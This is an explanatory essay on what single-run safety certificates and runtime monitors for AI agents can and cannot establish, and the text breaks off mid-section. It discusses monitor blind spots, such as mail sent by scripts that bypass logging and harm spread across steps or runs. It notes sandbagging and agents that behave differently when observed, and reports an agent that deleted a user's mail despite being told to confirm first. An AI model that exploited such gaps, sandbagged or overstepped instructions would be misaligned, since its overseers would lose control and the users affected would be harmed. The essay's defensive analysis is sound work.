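# What a per-trajectory safety certificate does and does not establish

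## Runs, systems and three kinds of certificate

A per-trajectory safety certificate is a checked statement that one run of a system, or the next step of that run, follows a stated rule. A system-level guarantee is stronger because it covers every run the system could produce or bounds the chance that a future run does harm. Engineers use the word "certificate" for both, and a claim about one run is easy to mistake for a claim about the system.

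Several fields have worked on the problem. Runtime verification researchers write programs that check other software while it runs. Control engineers put filters between a controller and the aircraft or robot it steers. Reliability engineers work out what failure rate can be claimed after a period without failures. These methods now apply to AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling outside services and sending messages.

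Some of those actions cannot be undone. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from its public interface and had Claude classify them. About 8,000 of them, or 0.8 percent, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent of all calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human who approves actions. But Anthropic examined each call separately and could not reconstruct how calls add up over a session. This matters because an agent can exceed a daily spending limit even when each payment looks acceptable.

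The model inside the agent changes too. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat it as an opaque controller that its operators replace every few months, so any safety argument about one particular model is soon out of date. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on agents that run on large language models (LLMs) and found no system with a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. Runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce rules, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons. The evidence is thin, and the reviewers gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

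### An office assistant with three rules

One example is an office assistant, an agent that reads files, sends mail and makes payments for its user. It works under three rules. It must not send confidential text to outsiders. It may pay out at most 1,000 dollars in any day. Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers a similar assistant, whose cap applies to each recipient separately and whose mail rule concerns personal information. Ray notes that a program can check the cap and the revocation rule exactly, using the data in the tool calls. Deciding whether a text contains personal information requires interpreting its meaning, so for that rule the checker has to rely on a judge that makes mistakes.

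### Runs, properties and monitors

A run is one full execution of the system. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) represents it as an infinite sequence of states, each of which follows from the previous one by a single action. A run that ends repeats its last state forever, so finished and unfinished runs have the same form. In one run, the assistant might open the invoice folder, pay a supplier 400 dollars, mail the receipt, and stop.

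The system is everything that produces runs, so the assistant as a system includes more than its model. The prompt, the tools, the contents of the mailbox and the people who write to it all affect which runs can occur. Knowing which runs the system can produce is enough for logical purposes, but assessing risk also requires knowing how probable they are.

A property is the set of runs that comply with some requirement. The payment cap is the set of all runs in which payments total no more than 1,000 dollars on any day, and a run satisfies the cap if it belongs to that set.

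Safety properties are the ones that forbid something. Alpern and Schneider's formal test is that every violation must show at some finite point and must be beyond repair. In symbols, P is a safety property if for every run σ

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P,

where σᵢ is the partial run made up of the first i states of σ. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, uses the common name for such a beginning, a bad prefix. If the assistant pays out 700 dollars at ten and 400 at noon, the run up to noon is a bad prefix for the cap, and a refund at one o'clock does not change that. All three of the assistant's rules are safety properties. Two of them depend on history: a payment of 400 dollars is fine on a quiet morning and a violation after the 700, and the same mail is fine before the user revokes access and forbidden afterwards.

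A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every user request eventually gets an answer. Every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. An assistant that has ignored a request for three weeks has not violated it, because it could still answer, and the same is true after any finite delay.

Rushby (2008) concludes in *Runtime Certification* that monitoring can ensure only safety properties. But a liveness property with a deadline is a safety property, so monitoring can cover it too. Rushby's example is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005. There was plenty of fuel on board, but the computer that moved it between tanks could not get its commands to the pumps. A monitor could never detect a violation of "the pumps eventually move fuel", because that property has no bad prefix, but it could detect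 a violation of "the pumps run at least once an hour". Similarly, a monitor can check that the assistant answers every request within one working day.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. In "Pay the invoice, and send the supplier no mail until then", the safety part forbids mail before payment, and the liveness part requires payment eventually. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs can be split into a safety property and a liveness property that must both hold. Their theorem does not cover requirements that compare several runs, which are called hyperproperties.

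A monitor is a component that reads a run and gives a verdict on it, but it need not intervene. A monitor for the payment cap takes a few lines of code to keep a total, reset it at midnight and raise a flag when it passes 1,000.

### Three claims that share a name

The most modest claim is that a finished run broke no rule, and a **finished-run certificate** is a checked version of that claim. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes one for AI agents. It represents an execution by a contract, a stream of recorded events and the context that someone else needs to replay it. An execution receives an "Execution Attestation Certificate" if it passes a set of checks, which include that the agent had authorization and that nobody altered the history. For the office assistant, such a certificate might certify that on Tuesday the assistant paid out 850 dollars, no outgoing mail contained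 confidential text, and no revocation occurred.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes a certificate that ties each value in an agent's answer to receipts from its tool calls, so that a checker can recompute the answer from the evidence. According to the paper, this establishes support in the trace, "not external truth". If a bank's software reports the wrong balance, an answer that repeats it still passes the check.

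A **next-step certificate** concerns an action that has not happened yet: "this next step keeps the run within safe limits." Control engineers have a well-developed version in the control barrier function, which *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) lists under the heading of safety certificates. It is a function h of the state x that is zero or positive exactly in the safe region. At every safe state there must be some command u under which h falls no faster than a set limit:

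sup over u of (rate of change of h at x under u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the system is to the edge, the slower it may approach it, and at the edge itself h may not fall at all. A safety filter takes whatever command the controller proposes and changes it as little as possible to meet the condition. The payment cap has a rough counterpart. Let h be what remains of the day's 1,000 dollars; with 250 left, a proposed payment of 300 would take h to −50, and the filter stops it.

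*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, says that such a check depends on the estimate of the current state, the model of what actions do, the treatment of uncertainty, and whether any permitted action exists. Software checks also depend on their inputs. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) attaches a precondition and a postcondition to each agent action, verifies them with the proof checker Lean, and chains the verified steps into a "trajectory certificate" for the run. In a file-system sandbox, the method blocked 67 percent of injected unsafe actions, against 28 percent for a plain list of forbidden patterns. The rest got through, although the proofs were sound, because the written conditions did not cover them.

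The third claim is "every run through this filter meets the bound." An **all-runs certificate** of this sort is what Baheri and Wei offer, in work that appeared after the review by Dantas and colleagues. Their filter, a shield, lists the tool calls that it permits in each situation. From logs of past episodes they compute a bound of the form

Pr[ the worst controller behind the filter does harm within T steps with probability ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

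where the outer probability refers to the luck of the draw in the logs. In their file-system sandbox the harm budget ε was 0.05, δ was 0.05 and the horizon T was ten executed calls. Translated to the office assistant: with 95 percent confidence in the data, the chance of an irreversible violation within ten calls is at most 5 percent, whichever model makes the proposals.

The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. A short list of yes-or-no facts about the situation must capture everything that affects what happens next, stopping must always be possible and safe, and the environment must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

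The terms "certificate" and "certified" do not reliably indicate which claim is being made. *BarrierBench* (2025) defines a "barrier certificate" as a function whose existence proves that all trajectories from a given set of starting states avoid the unsafe states for all time. This all-runs claim has no probability or time horizon, and it requires a mathematical model of how the system moves. Aviation authorities use the term differently. For Rushby, certification is a judgement that deploying a given system in a given context carries no unacceptable risk, and runtime monitoring is one piece of evidence for it. Ray states that "certified" in his paper does not mean "universal semantic safety", and other authors could usefully include a similar clarification.

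### One run and all runs

R(S) is the set of runs that a system S can produce. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, S satisfies a property P when every run in R(S) belongs to P, written R(S) ⊆ P. A finished-run certificate establishes r ∈ P for one run r. Since S produced r, at least one run of S complies, which refutes the claim "every run of S fails" but very little else. An assistant that never breaks the payment cap could have produced Tuesday's log, but so could one that breaks it every day of the year except that Tuesday.

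A violation is far more informative than a clean run, because a single run outside P refutes R(S) ⊆ P. If p is the chance that a run breaks the rule, one clean run rules out p = 1 and makes high values less plausible. But this is weak evidence, since an assistant that breaks the cap one day in ten still has a clean day nine times out of ten. A clean run establishes R(S) ⊆ P only if the system has exactly one possible run, and an agent that answers other people's mail has many.

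Next-step certificates combine within a run. A run has violated nothing before its first step, so if each step keeps it compliant, then by induction no part of the run so far is a bad prefix. This conclusion covers only that run. To extend it to all runs, somebody has to prove that the checking mechanism checks every action in every run, gives correct verdicts, and always has a safe alternative when it blocks an action.

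An all-runs certificate with a probabilistic bound also does not replace the record of a single run. If the bound on the probability of an unsafe run is 5 percent, any particular run may still have been unsafe, and an auditor who wants to know whether it was needs the log.

An incident from February 2026 shows that a series of clean runs does not establish that an agent will be safe under different conditions. Goldman (2026) reported that Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, had tried out an email workflow with the agent OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks. In her real inbox, the agent deleted her mail and ignored her instruction to ask for confirmation first. According to Fortune (2026), the real inbox was too large for the guardrail prompts that had worked in the trial. Nobody had issued formal certificates for the trial runs, but certificates would not have helped, because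 they would have been true but applied only to runs with a small inbox.

Replacing the model raises the same difficulty. Tuesday's certificate is still true of Tuesday's run, but the system is now different, with a different R(S), and may not even be able to produce that run. Baheri and Wei designed their certificate to remain valid when the model is replaced, provided that the environment, the tools, the permissions and the definition of harm don't change.

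## What a passed check on one run establishes

Suppose the office assistant has a monitor that never misapplies its rule. Real monitors make mistakes, but an error-free one shows the most that a passed check can establish.

### From a rule to a verdict

Runtime verification checks whether a single run r of a system S satisfies a formal rule P, written r ∈ P. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, contrast it with model checking, which checks whether every run of S satisfies the rule, written R(S) ⊆ P. Checking one run usually takes far less computation. It also requires no description of the system's inner workings, so engineers can monitor a black box, such as an agent that runs on another company's language model.

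During a run, a monitor has only the beginning of the run to go on. Bauer and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on a rule φ after the events u:

- *violated*, if no continuation of u satisfies φ;
- *satisfied*, if every continuation of u satisfies φ;
- *inconclusive*, in all other cases.

A bad prefix produces "violated", and a good prefix produces "satisfied". To show why two verdicts are too few, Bauer and colleagues use a C++ program that must not start a thread until it has finished initialising. If a thread starts too early, the violation is final. If initialisation finishes first, the program has met the rule whatever it does later. Until one of these happens, both "true" and "false" would be misleading.

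Software can build such a monitor from the rule itself. An engineer writes the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events. The assistant's third rule, that it must send nothing more once the user revokes its access, becomes

G(revoke → G ¬send),

where G means "at every point from now on" and ¬ means "not". The software translates both the rule and its negation into automata. An automaton consists of states and of transitions, which fix the states that can follow each event. These two automata classify infinite runs, so the software adapts them to finite ones by marking each state from which an acceptable infinite run is still possible. The rule's automaton then accepts u exactly when the run can still comply, and the negation's automaton accepts u exactly when the run can still break the rule.

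The two automata run side by side. If the rule's automaton rejects u, the verdict is "violated". If the negation's automaton rejects u, it is "satisfied", and if both accept, it is "inconclusive". A last step merges redundant states. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule. But when Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a published collection of specification patterns, the number stayed in the same range as the rule's length.

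The finished monitor for the assistant's third rule has three states: access in force, access revoked, and rule broken. It passes through all three when run on a short log.

| Time | Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Assistant reads an invoice | Access in force | Inconclusive |
| 09:05 | Assistant sends a receipt | Access in force | Inconclusive |
| 11:30 | User revokes access | Access revoked | Inconclusive |
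| 11:31 | Assistant reads the calendar | Access revoked | Inconclusive |
| 11:34 | Assistant sends a mail | Rule broken | Violated |
| 11:40 | User restores access | Rule broken | Violated |

The alarm comes at 11:34, the first moment the violation is certain. No transition leads out of the "rule broken" state, so the verdict stays the same after the user restores access.

Now suppose the assistant never sent the 11:34 mail. The verdict at 11:40 is then "inconclusive", and it stays that way while the run continues, because a forbidden mail could always come next. This monitor therefore has no state with the verdict "satisfied". The same is true for most safety properties, because a finite log can refute them but cannot confirm that they will hold for the rest of the run. Rules that expire are an exception. "Pay out at most 1,000 dollars on Tuesday" becomes "satisfied" when Tuesday ends, if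 the assistant has kept to it.

Knowledge of the system can also make confirmation possible. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines verdicts for an observer who has a model of the system and so considers only the continuations it can produce. In one example, a system emits ordinary events until it emits either an error or a recovery signal, and after that only ordinary events. A recovery signal therefore justifies the verdict "satisfied" for the rule "no error ever occurs", which no finite log of an unknown system could justify. Likewise, if revocation disabled the assistant's mail account, the monitor could report "satisfied" at 11:30. But that verdict would rest mainly on a claim about every run of the system, that a disabled account sends no mail. A certificate for a finished run depends on a smaller claim of the same kind, that the run has ended.

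### Rules that a monitor cannot settle

Under some rules, a run can begin in a way that leaves the verdict "inconclusive" whatever happens next. Bauer and colleagues call such a beginning an "ugly prefix", meaning that no further events can turn it into a good or a bad one. A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, so a definite verdict always remains possible, though not guaranteed. For example, the assistant's third rule is monitorable, but a compliant run that goes on forever never receives a definite verdict.

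The standard example of an unmonitorable rule is GFp, "p happens infinitely often", where F means "now or at some later point". *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) illustrates it with a drone that must reach its destination and leave it infinitely often. For the office assistant, such a rule might be "keep checking the inbox forever". Whatever the log contains, the assistant could go on checking forever or never check again, so every prefix is ugly.

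Such rules are common. Of the 97 usable formulas in the collection of patterns, 43 produced a monitor whose only verdict was "inconclusive". *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) proposes a different semantics that makes more rules monitorable. A simpler fix is to add a deadline, as in Rushby's fuel pump example. "Check the inbox at least once an hour", for instance, is a safety property.

Every safety property is monitorable, and so is every co-safety property. A co-safety property, such as "pay the invoice eventually", is one where any run that satisfies it shows this at some finite point. Some monitorable properties belong to neither class, and Bauer and colleagues conclude that the popular belief that monitoring suits only safety properties is misleading. Rushby's narrower conclusion still holds because it concerns what a monitor can ensure, and a monitor can confirm that a payment happened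 but cannot make the assistant pay.

The difference between these classes affects what an auditor can conclude when a monitor never raises an alarm. With a safety property, an endless run without an alarm has complied. This does not hold for the rule "file every document in folder P or folder Q until the auditor signs off, or else file every document in P forever". If the auditor never signs off, a run that uses only P complies and a run that uses only Q does not, yet the monitor reports "inconclusive" forever for both.

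### Evidence attached to the verdict

Anyone who was not present when the monitor ran has to trust whoever operated it and kept the log. Several methods reduce that need by attaching evidence to the verdict.

One of them protects the log. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, represent a run as a sequence of events, each with a type, a timestamp, some content and a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes when the data change. Each hash also covers the one before it:

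hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where eᵢ is the i-th event and H is the hash function. If somebody deletes the 11:34 mail from the log, the later hashes no longer match. However, a person who controls the whole log could recompute all of them, so the chain is convincing only if an outsider already holds a copy of a later hash.

Certified control attaches evidence to an action before it happens. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Certified Control* for self-driving cars, where a monitor must judge whether the road ahead is clear. A monitor simple enough to verify does this badly in snow. With a plain threshold on the share of laser reflections that come from nearby objects, it will either stop the car for snowflakes or miss a motorcycle. A monitor that can distinguish the two needs complex perception software, which is hard to verify.

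Jackson and colleagues leave the difficult work to the main controller. It filters out the snow and gives the monitor a certificate, which contains the proposed action and a selection of laser readings that bear the sensor's digital signature. The monitor then checks that

- every point lies at least the stopping distance away;
- the points span the whole cross-section of the lane;
- the gaps between neighbouring points stay below a set limit.

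An obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps would have interrupted at least one reading, so no such obstacle can be closer than the stopping distance. The team checked this argument with an automated solver for up to 100 points and proved the monitor's code correct by hand.

They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow. They also altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The missing points left a gap, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162, although 2,064 of the controller's lines are from two software libraries.

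Koomullil's trajectory certificates use a Lean proof about the whole chain of actions as evidence. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that every action met its conditions and started in the state where the previous one ended. The proof needs no axioms, but Koomullil points out that this describes how the proof works and does not show that the human-written conditions are adequate.

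Cryptography can convince somebody who has access to neither the agent nor its private data. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes translating a policy into a polynomial that equals zero when the policy holds and is positive when it does not. An equation between two quantities becomes the square of their difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the assistant may pay an amount a only if it equals the invoice amount b and the payee's number p is 7 or 12. The polynomial is

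(a − b)² + (p − 7)²(p − 12)².

A payment of 400 dollars to payee 7 on an invoice for 400 gives 0. Paying 410 instead gives 100, and paying the right amount to payee 9 gives 36.

The agent attaches a short cryptographic proof that private data exist for which the polynomial is zero. The recipient can check this proof without seeing the data or repeating the computation, and a false claim has only a small, known chance of passing. If the invoice is among the private data, the public part of the certificate must tie the proof to the real invoice. Otherwise any invented invoice for the right amount would pass, because the proof shows only that suitable data exist. Gabbay describes a design and a roadmap, but has not yet built the compiler or measured the resources needed to produce proofs.

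### From the encoded rule to actual harm

Each of these proofs establishes that an encoded condition held for some recorded data. To conclude that the run did no harm, we also need the record to be complete, its contents to be true, and the condition to capture the harm.

A hash chain cannot show that a record is complete, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. Bollig analyses this problem using systems whose errors the observer cannot see. In one, a visible signal always follows an error two steps later, so the observer can infer the error. In a second, the signal always comes but may take arbitrarily long. In a third, the visible events after an error are the same as those in an error-free run, so no monitor can detect the error.

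The office assistant could be a system of this last kind. Its monitor reads calls to the mail tool, but if the assistant can also run scripts, a script could send mail without producing a "send" event. The log would then look the same as that of a compliant run. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for limited visibility, including "unknown, but it will never be violated from the monitor's point of view". Such a verdict is more accurate than "satisfied", but the monitor still would not detect the mail sent by the script.

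A complete record can still contain false data. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank in a trial alongside the normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a conversion rule had dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. Even an exact comparison of the converted names with the list would not have helped. A digital signature does not solve this problem either, because it shows which sensor or database supplied a value, and a false reading from a faulty sensor can still carry a valid signature. Jackson and colleagues therefore keep the car's sensors and actuators (the parts that steer and brake) among the components that must be trusted.

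Rushby describes an aircraft incident with this kind of cause. In 2005, a unit that supplied motion data to the autopilot of a Boeing 777 restarted near Perth with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure assumed that at most one would be faulty, and the autopilot responded to essentially random inputs. Rushby adds that directly checking this assumption in flight would not have been feasible, because software cannot always detect which components are faulty.

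Even with true and complete data, the encoded condition may differ from the harm that people want to prevent. The six unsafe actions that passed in Koomullil's sandbox are examples. Five were file deletions within a budget of five, and the checker blocked the next deletion. Whether the five deletions would do harm depends on which files they remove, but the budget limits only their number. The other action was an attempt to move a recently modified file, which passed because the conditions for moving files set no age limit.

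The laser certificate has similar gaps. It cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and a tall, thin object could fit between the laser points. Jackson and colleagues correctly reply that the checked properties still hold, and that the gaps limit what those properties imply for safety on the road, which is what passengers care about.

A badly chosen condition can itself also cause harm. The display system of an Airbus A300 treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and in 1997 it reset itself when the aircraft really did roll faster than that. According to Rushby, the pilots were recovering from a major upset when their displays went blank.

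The assistant's third rule also requires someone to decide whether a calendar invitation or an upload to a shared folder counts as "send". Its formula forbids the assistant from sending anything after a revocation, even if the user later restores access, which is probably not what the user wants.

### The run as the unit of safety

Ng and colleagues argue that the right unit of safety for agents is the run with checkable evidence, not the model. They propose a "runtime contract" that the harness, the software connecting a model to its tools and surroundings, enforces. The preventive part of the contract consists of sandboxes, permission gates and monitors. Under the rest, which concerns evidence, the harness accepts a task as complete only if the run contains specific artefacts that a program can verify without relying on the model's account.

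They call such artefacts hard evidence. A repeated run of a test suite is one example. The model's written reasoning is soft evidence, because accepting it means trusting the model. Under this contract, if the office assistant's task were "pay the invoice", the harness would check the bank's records for the transaction rather than accept the assistant's statement that it had paid.

Ng and colleagues support their position with four audits:

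- They collected 52 incidents with AI agents and language models from March 2016 to January 2026. They judged that a working harness would have fully prevented 40 and mitigated 11. The exception was Meta's CICERO, whose failure they attributed mainly to the model's internal goals.
- They examined 31 undisputed cases, and one disputed one, in which a system reported success although the result was wrong, incomplete or harmful. In one case, a lawyer filed a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, which a citation lookup would have exposed.
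- They compared 12 agent systems and harnesses. Eleven recorded the output of tools and nine recorded file changes, but only two required evidence before accepting a result: GitHub's Copilot agent and OSWorld, which is a benchmark.
- They searched the titles of 28,560 papers from three large machine learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. They estimate that papers on safety through training outnumbered papers on controls at deployment by 8 to 12 times.

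The comparison of systems is good evidence that few agents must prove their results. The incident survey is weaker evidence. Ng and colleagues used public reports to judge what would have happened if a missing control had been in place, and they treat the result as a recurring pattern, not as causal proof. Incident reports also leave out cases where a model's training prevented harm, so the survey cannot show that runtime controls matter more than training. The count of titles shows where researchers focus their attention but doesn't measure what works.

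A run can also pass a check on hard evidence without achieving the real aim. Ng and colleagues cite a study of a coding benchmark in which 7.8 percent of apparently correct patches failed when researchers ran more of the developers' tests. They acknowledge that unreliable tests lead to wrong decisions at the gate, but claim that the contract assigns responsibility better because the agent has to produce the evidence and the harness has to check it. They also accept that evidence of completion may come too late. If a coding agent deletes a database, a check on its final report can expose the damage, but only an earlier control, such as a permission gate, could have prevented it.

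Ng and colleagues say the contract applies to effects, in answer to the objection that open-ended work has no standard of completion that a program could check. For example, the assistant may draft a letter freely, but sending it requires a record of the recipient, text, attachments and approval. Where no checkable standard exists, the harness should refer consequential actions to a human.

Certifying a single run is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether yesterday's payments were in order. It is less useful to a manager who must decide whether the assistant may make payments tomorrow. The manager needs to know that the harness will apply the same gates to every payment, including ones nobody has anticipated, which is a fact about the system rather than about one run.

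### A check inside an assurance case

For Rushby, the evidence from a runtime check belongs in an assurance case, which contains claims about acceptable risk, other evidence such as tests and analyses, and an argument that connects them. Rushby suggests giving the argument the form of a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R.

Here S is the system or its design, R is the requirement, and the A's are the assumptions under which S meets R. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be proved from what is written to its left.

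For the office assistant, R could be "no message leaves after the user revokes access", and S could be a mail gateway that blocks messages on the monitor's verdict. The proof would need at least these assumptions:

- A₁: the gateway is the only route by which the assistant can send messages.
- A₂: the monitor learns of a revocation before the gateway handles any later message.
- A₃: the "send" event covers every kind of message that the user cares about.

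A clean log from the monitor does not establish A₁, A₂ or A₃. Engineers could support A₁ by inspecting the network configuration and A₂ by testing for delays. To support A₃, someone has to review the assistant's tools and ask the user what counts as a message.

Writing the assumptions down also shows engineers what else to monitor. For example, a second monitor could watch the network for mail that bypasses the gateway. Rushby notes that a failed assumption need not mean imminent danger, because the current run may not depend on it. Engineers can respond with anything from a log entry to an immediate repair. Where they cannot check an assumption directly, they can compare the system's current behaviour with its behaviour during testing. A difference may indicate an error or only a situation that the tests did not cover.

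Rushby also advises taking the monitored rules from the assurance case rather than from the detailed requirements for each software unit. Critical aviation software usually meets those requirements, and serious failures tend to arise elsewhere. Faulty requirements were the root cause of the A340 incident, so a monitor that checked the fuel computers against them would have found nothing wrong.

Runtime checks in this scheme supplement the work engineers do before deployment, and their value depends on the rest of the argument. If an administrator gives the assistant access to a second mail server, A₁ becomes false. The monitor's verdicts on the events it receives are as accurate as before, but they no longer support the claim that no message leaves after revocation.

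## Safety claims that no single run can settle

Even when every assumption in an assurance case holds, a system can pass all its checks and still do harm. One cause is that each check covers too little of what the system did, which engineers can fix by keeping records across steps or runs. The other is that some safety claims compare what the system does in one situation with what it would do in another, so the log of a single run cannot settle them, however long it is.

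### Harm that builds up over steps

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads customers' emails, saves the data to a working file and sends it through an outside mail service. Each step is a normal part of the job, but the outgoing message contains raw customer data. A checker that judged each step alone would probably approve all four.

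This leak still lies within one run, so a safety property can describe it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a simple rule that forbids a system from writing to the network after it has read a file. A run that breaks the rule has a bad prefix, which ends at the network write. To detect a violation, a monitor only has to record whether the system has read a file.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules convert this information into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The monitor uses past runs to estimate a table P of the probabilities of moving from one level to another in one step. The entry of Pʰ for the current level and "violated" is the estimated chance of a violation within h steps. The monitor intervenes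 if this chance exceeds a threshold.

Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and tested several monitors on 72 of those runs, 38 of which contained a violation.

| Monitor | Violating runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| The same judge with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
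| Monitor with a cumulative record | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The extra context mostly made the judge more likely to flag any run. But the comparison favours the cumulative monitor, because the same rules compute its record and supplied most of the test labels. The rules cover tools and files but not the text of an email, so an agent that removes personal details before sending can still be counted as violating. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks were counted as violations.

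*NEXUS* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing the same monitor with and without memory of the session. Without memory, the monitor caught none of 95 unsafe steps, and with memory it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 legitimate sessions. A sample that small is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 14 percent. The researchers wrote the sessions themselves, so the result shows that memory can supply the missing information, but not how often it would in practice.

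When several agents share the work, the memory has to follow the data between them. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that adds the figures to a budget report, and a sales agent that mails the report to a customer. The system passes all agents' actions through one checkpoint with a shared record, so it can detect the payroll data in the final mail. It cannot do this for actions that bypass the checkpoint.

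### Harm that builds up over runs

Suppose the office assistant starts a new run for every invoice, and its monitor resets its total to zero each time. On Tuesday, three runs pay 400 dollars each. Each run can receive a true certificate that it paid no more than 1,000 dollars, although together they paid 1,200 and broke the daily cap.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) describes a purchasing agent with the same problem. The agent is allowed to spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day, but it makes three $90 purchases in one day, for a total of $270. Checking each purchase more accurately would not catch the violation, because no single purchase contains the day's total.

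The fix is to store the total outside the run, so that the monitor adds the third payment to the 800 dollars already spent. This effectively treats the whole day as one run. The cap is then an ordinary safety property again, and the bad prefix ends at the third payment.

A check against a stored total can still fail if it overlaps with another check. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives an example in which a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each request a transfer of 1. Both checks read the old total of 9 and approve, so the team ends up spending 11. To prevent this, the system must either reserve the credit when it approves a transfer or check again immediately before the transfer takes effect. Human approval can also go out of date if other payments use up the budget while the reviewer is deciding.

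Keeping a total is not enough to detect some failures. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance application that passes through a chain of summaries. Each summary is faithful to the one before, but only one of five important facts reaches the underwriter, who approves an application that would have gone to further review if the underwriter had seen the full file. To catch the error, somebody would have to keep the original file and work out the decision again from it, which they admit costs nearly as much as deciding without automation. They also point out that a total is wrong if the system fails to recognise that two accounts belong to the same customer. Their constructed examples show how such failures can arise but not how common they are.

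### Claims that compare runs

In all these cases the harm is part of what happened, and a longer record reveals it. But a safety claim can also be that the price the assistant quotes to client B does not depend on client A's confidential file. The log shows that the assistant quoted 5,000 dollars. To tell whether A's file made a difference, we need to know what the assistant would have quoted if the file had been different. That quote would come from another run, so a longer log of the first run would not include it.

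Clarkson and Schneider introduced hyperproperties to describe such claims. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, in effect a list of permitted systems. A system S satisfies a hyperproperty **H** if R(S) ∈ **H**. Every property of runs has a matching hyperproperty, which permits exactly the systems whose runs all have the property. But many hyperproperties match no property of runs.

The best-known example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what people without access to the secrets can observe. One version, in simplified form, is

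for all runs t and t′ in R(S): if t and t′ have the same public inputs, they have the same public outputs.

A violation of this version of noninterference consists of two runs with the same public inputs and different public outputs. Either run could belong to a compliant system, so neither is a violation by itself. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation can be detected from finite beginnings of at most k runs. This version of noninterference is 2-safety, and an ordinary safety property is 1-safety.

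The claim that an agent behaves the same when observed also needs at least two runs, one with signs of observation and one without. So does a claim of sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does worse than it could. If the assistant fails a bookkeeping test, the log is consistent with both inability and deliberate failure. Evidence that it held back has to come from another run, for example one in which it solves the same problems when it has no reason to fail.

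Clarkson and Schneider proved that any k-safety hyperproperty of a system can be restated as a safety property of k copies running side by side. An ordinary monitor could therefore check the combined run, but someone has to produce the extra runs. If they arrive one at a time, the monitor may have to store them, because a new run can conflict with any earlier one.

For some rules, storing every run is still not enough. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) discusses a requirement that every run have a partner with the same public output but a dummy value in place of the secret. In a messaging app, for instance, the partner might have an empty address book. If the number of runs has no limit, a missing partner could always appear later, so a monitor can never report a violation.

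Engineers can sometimes replace such a claim with a stricter rule that can be checked on a single run. In taint tracking, software labels confidential values and blocks any output that contains data derived from them. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) explains that this reliably stops direct flows of data, with some false alarms, but misses secrets that influence only the agent's choices. Suppose the assistant reads a confidential plan to close an office and then emails that office's public staff list to a recruiter. The email contains nothing confidential, but the assistant sent it because of the plan. To rule out such influence within one run, a monitor would have to block nearly every disclosure made after the agent reads unauthorised material.

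Blocking runs can even create a violation. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with no fixed rule for choosing among them. The system satisfies the requirement that its possible outputs do not depend on the secret. If a filter removes every run except those that output the secret bit, the remaining system violates that requirement. Blocking runs cannot create a violation of an ordinary safety property, which is the kind of rule a shield can enforce, or of a k-safety hyperproperty.

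### How much one run can reveal

One log can still be evidence of a leak. If a service tells a customer that their delivery address is "O+", the value probably came from another record. In *The Oversight Gap* (September 2026), Xu calculated how well any monitor could do with a single log.

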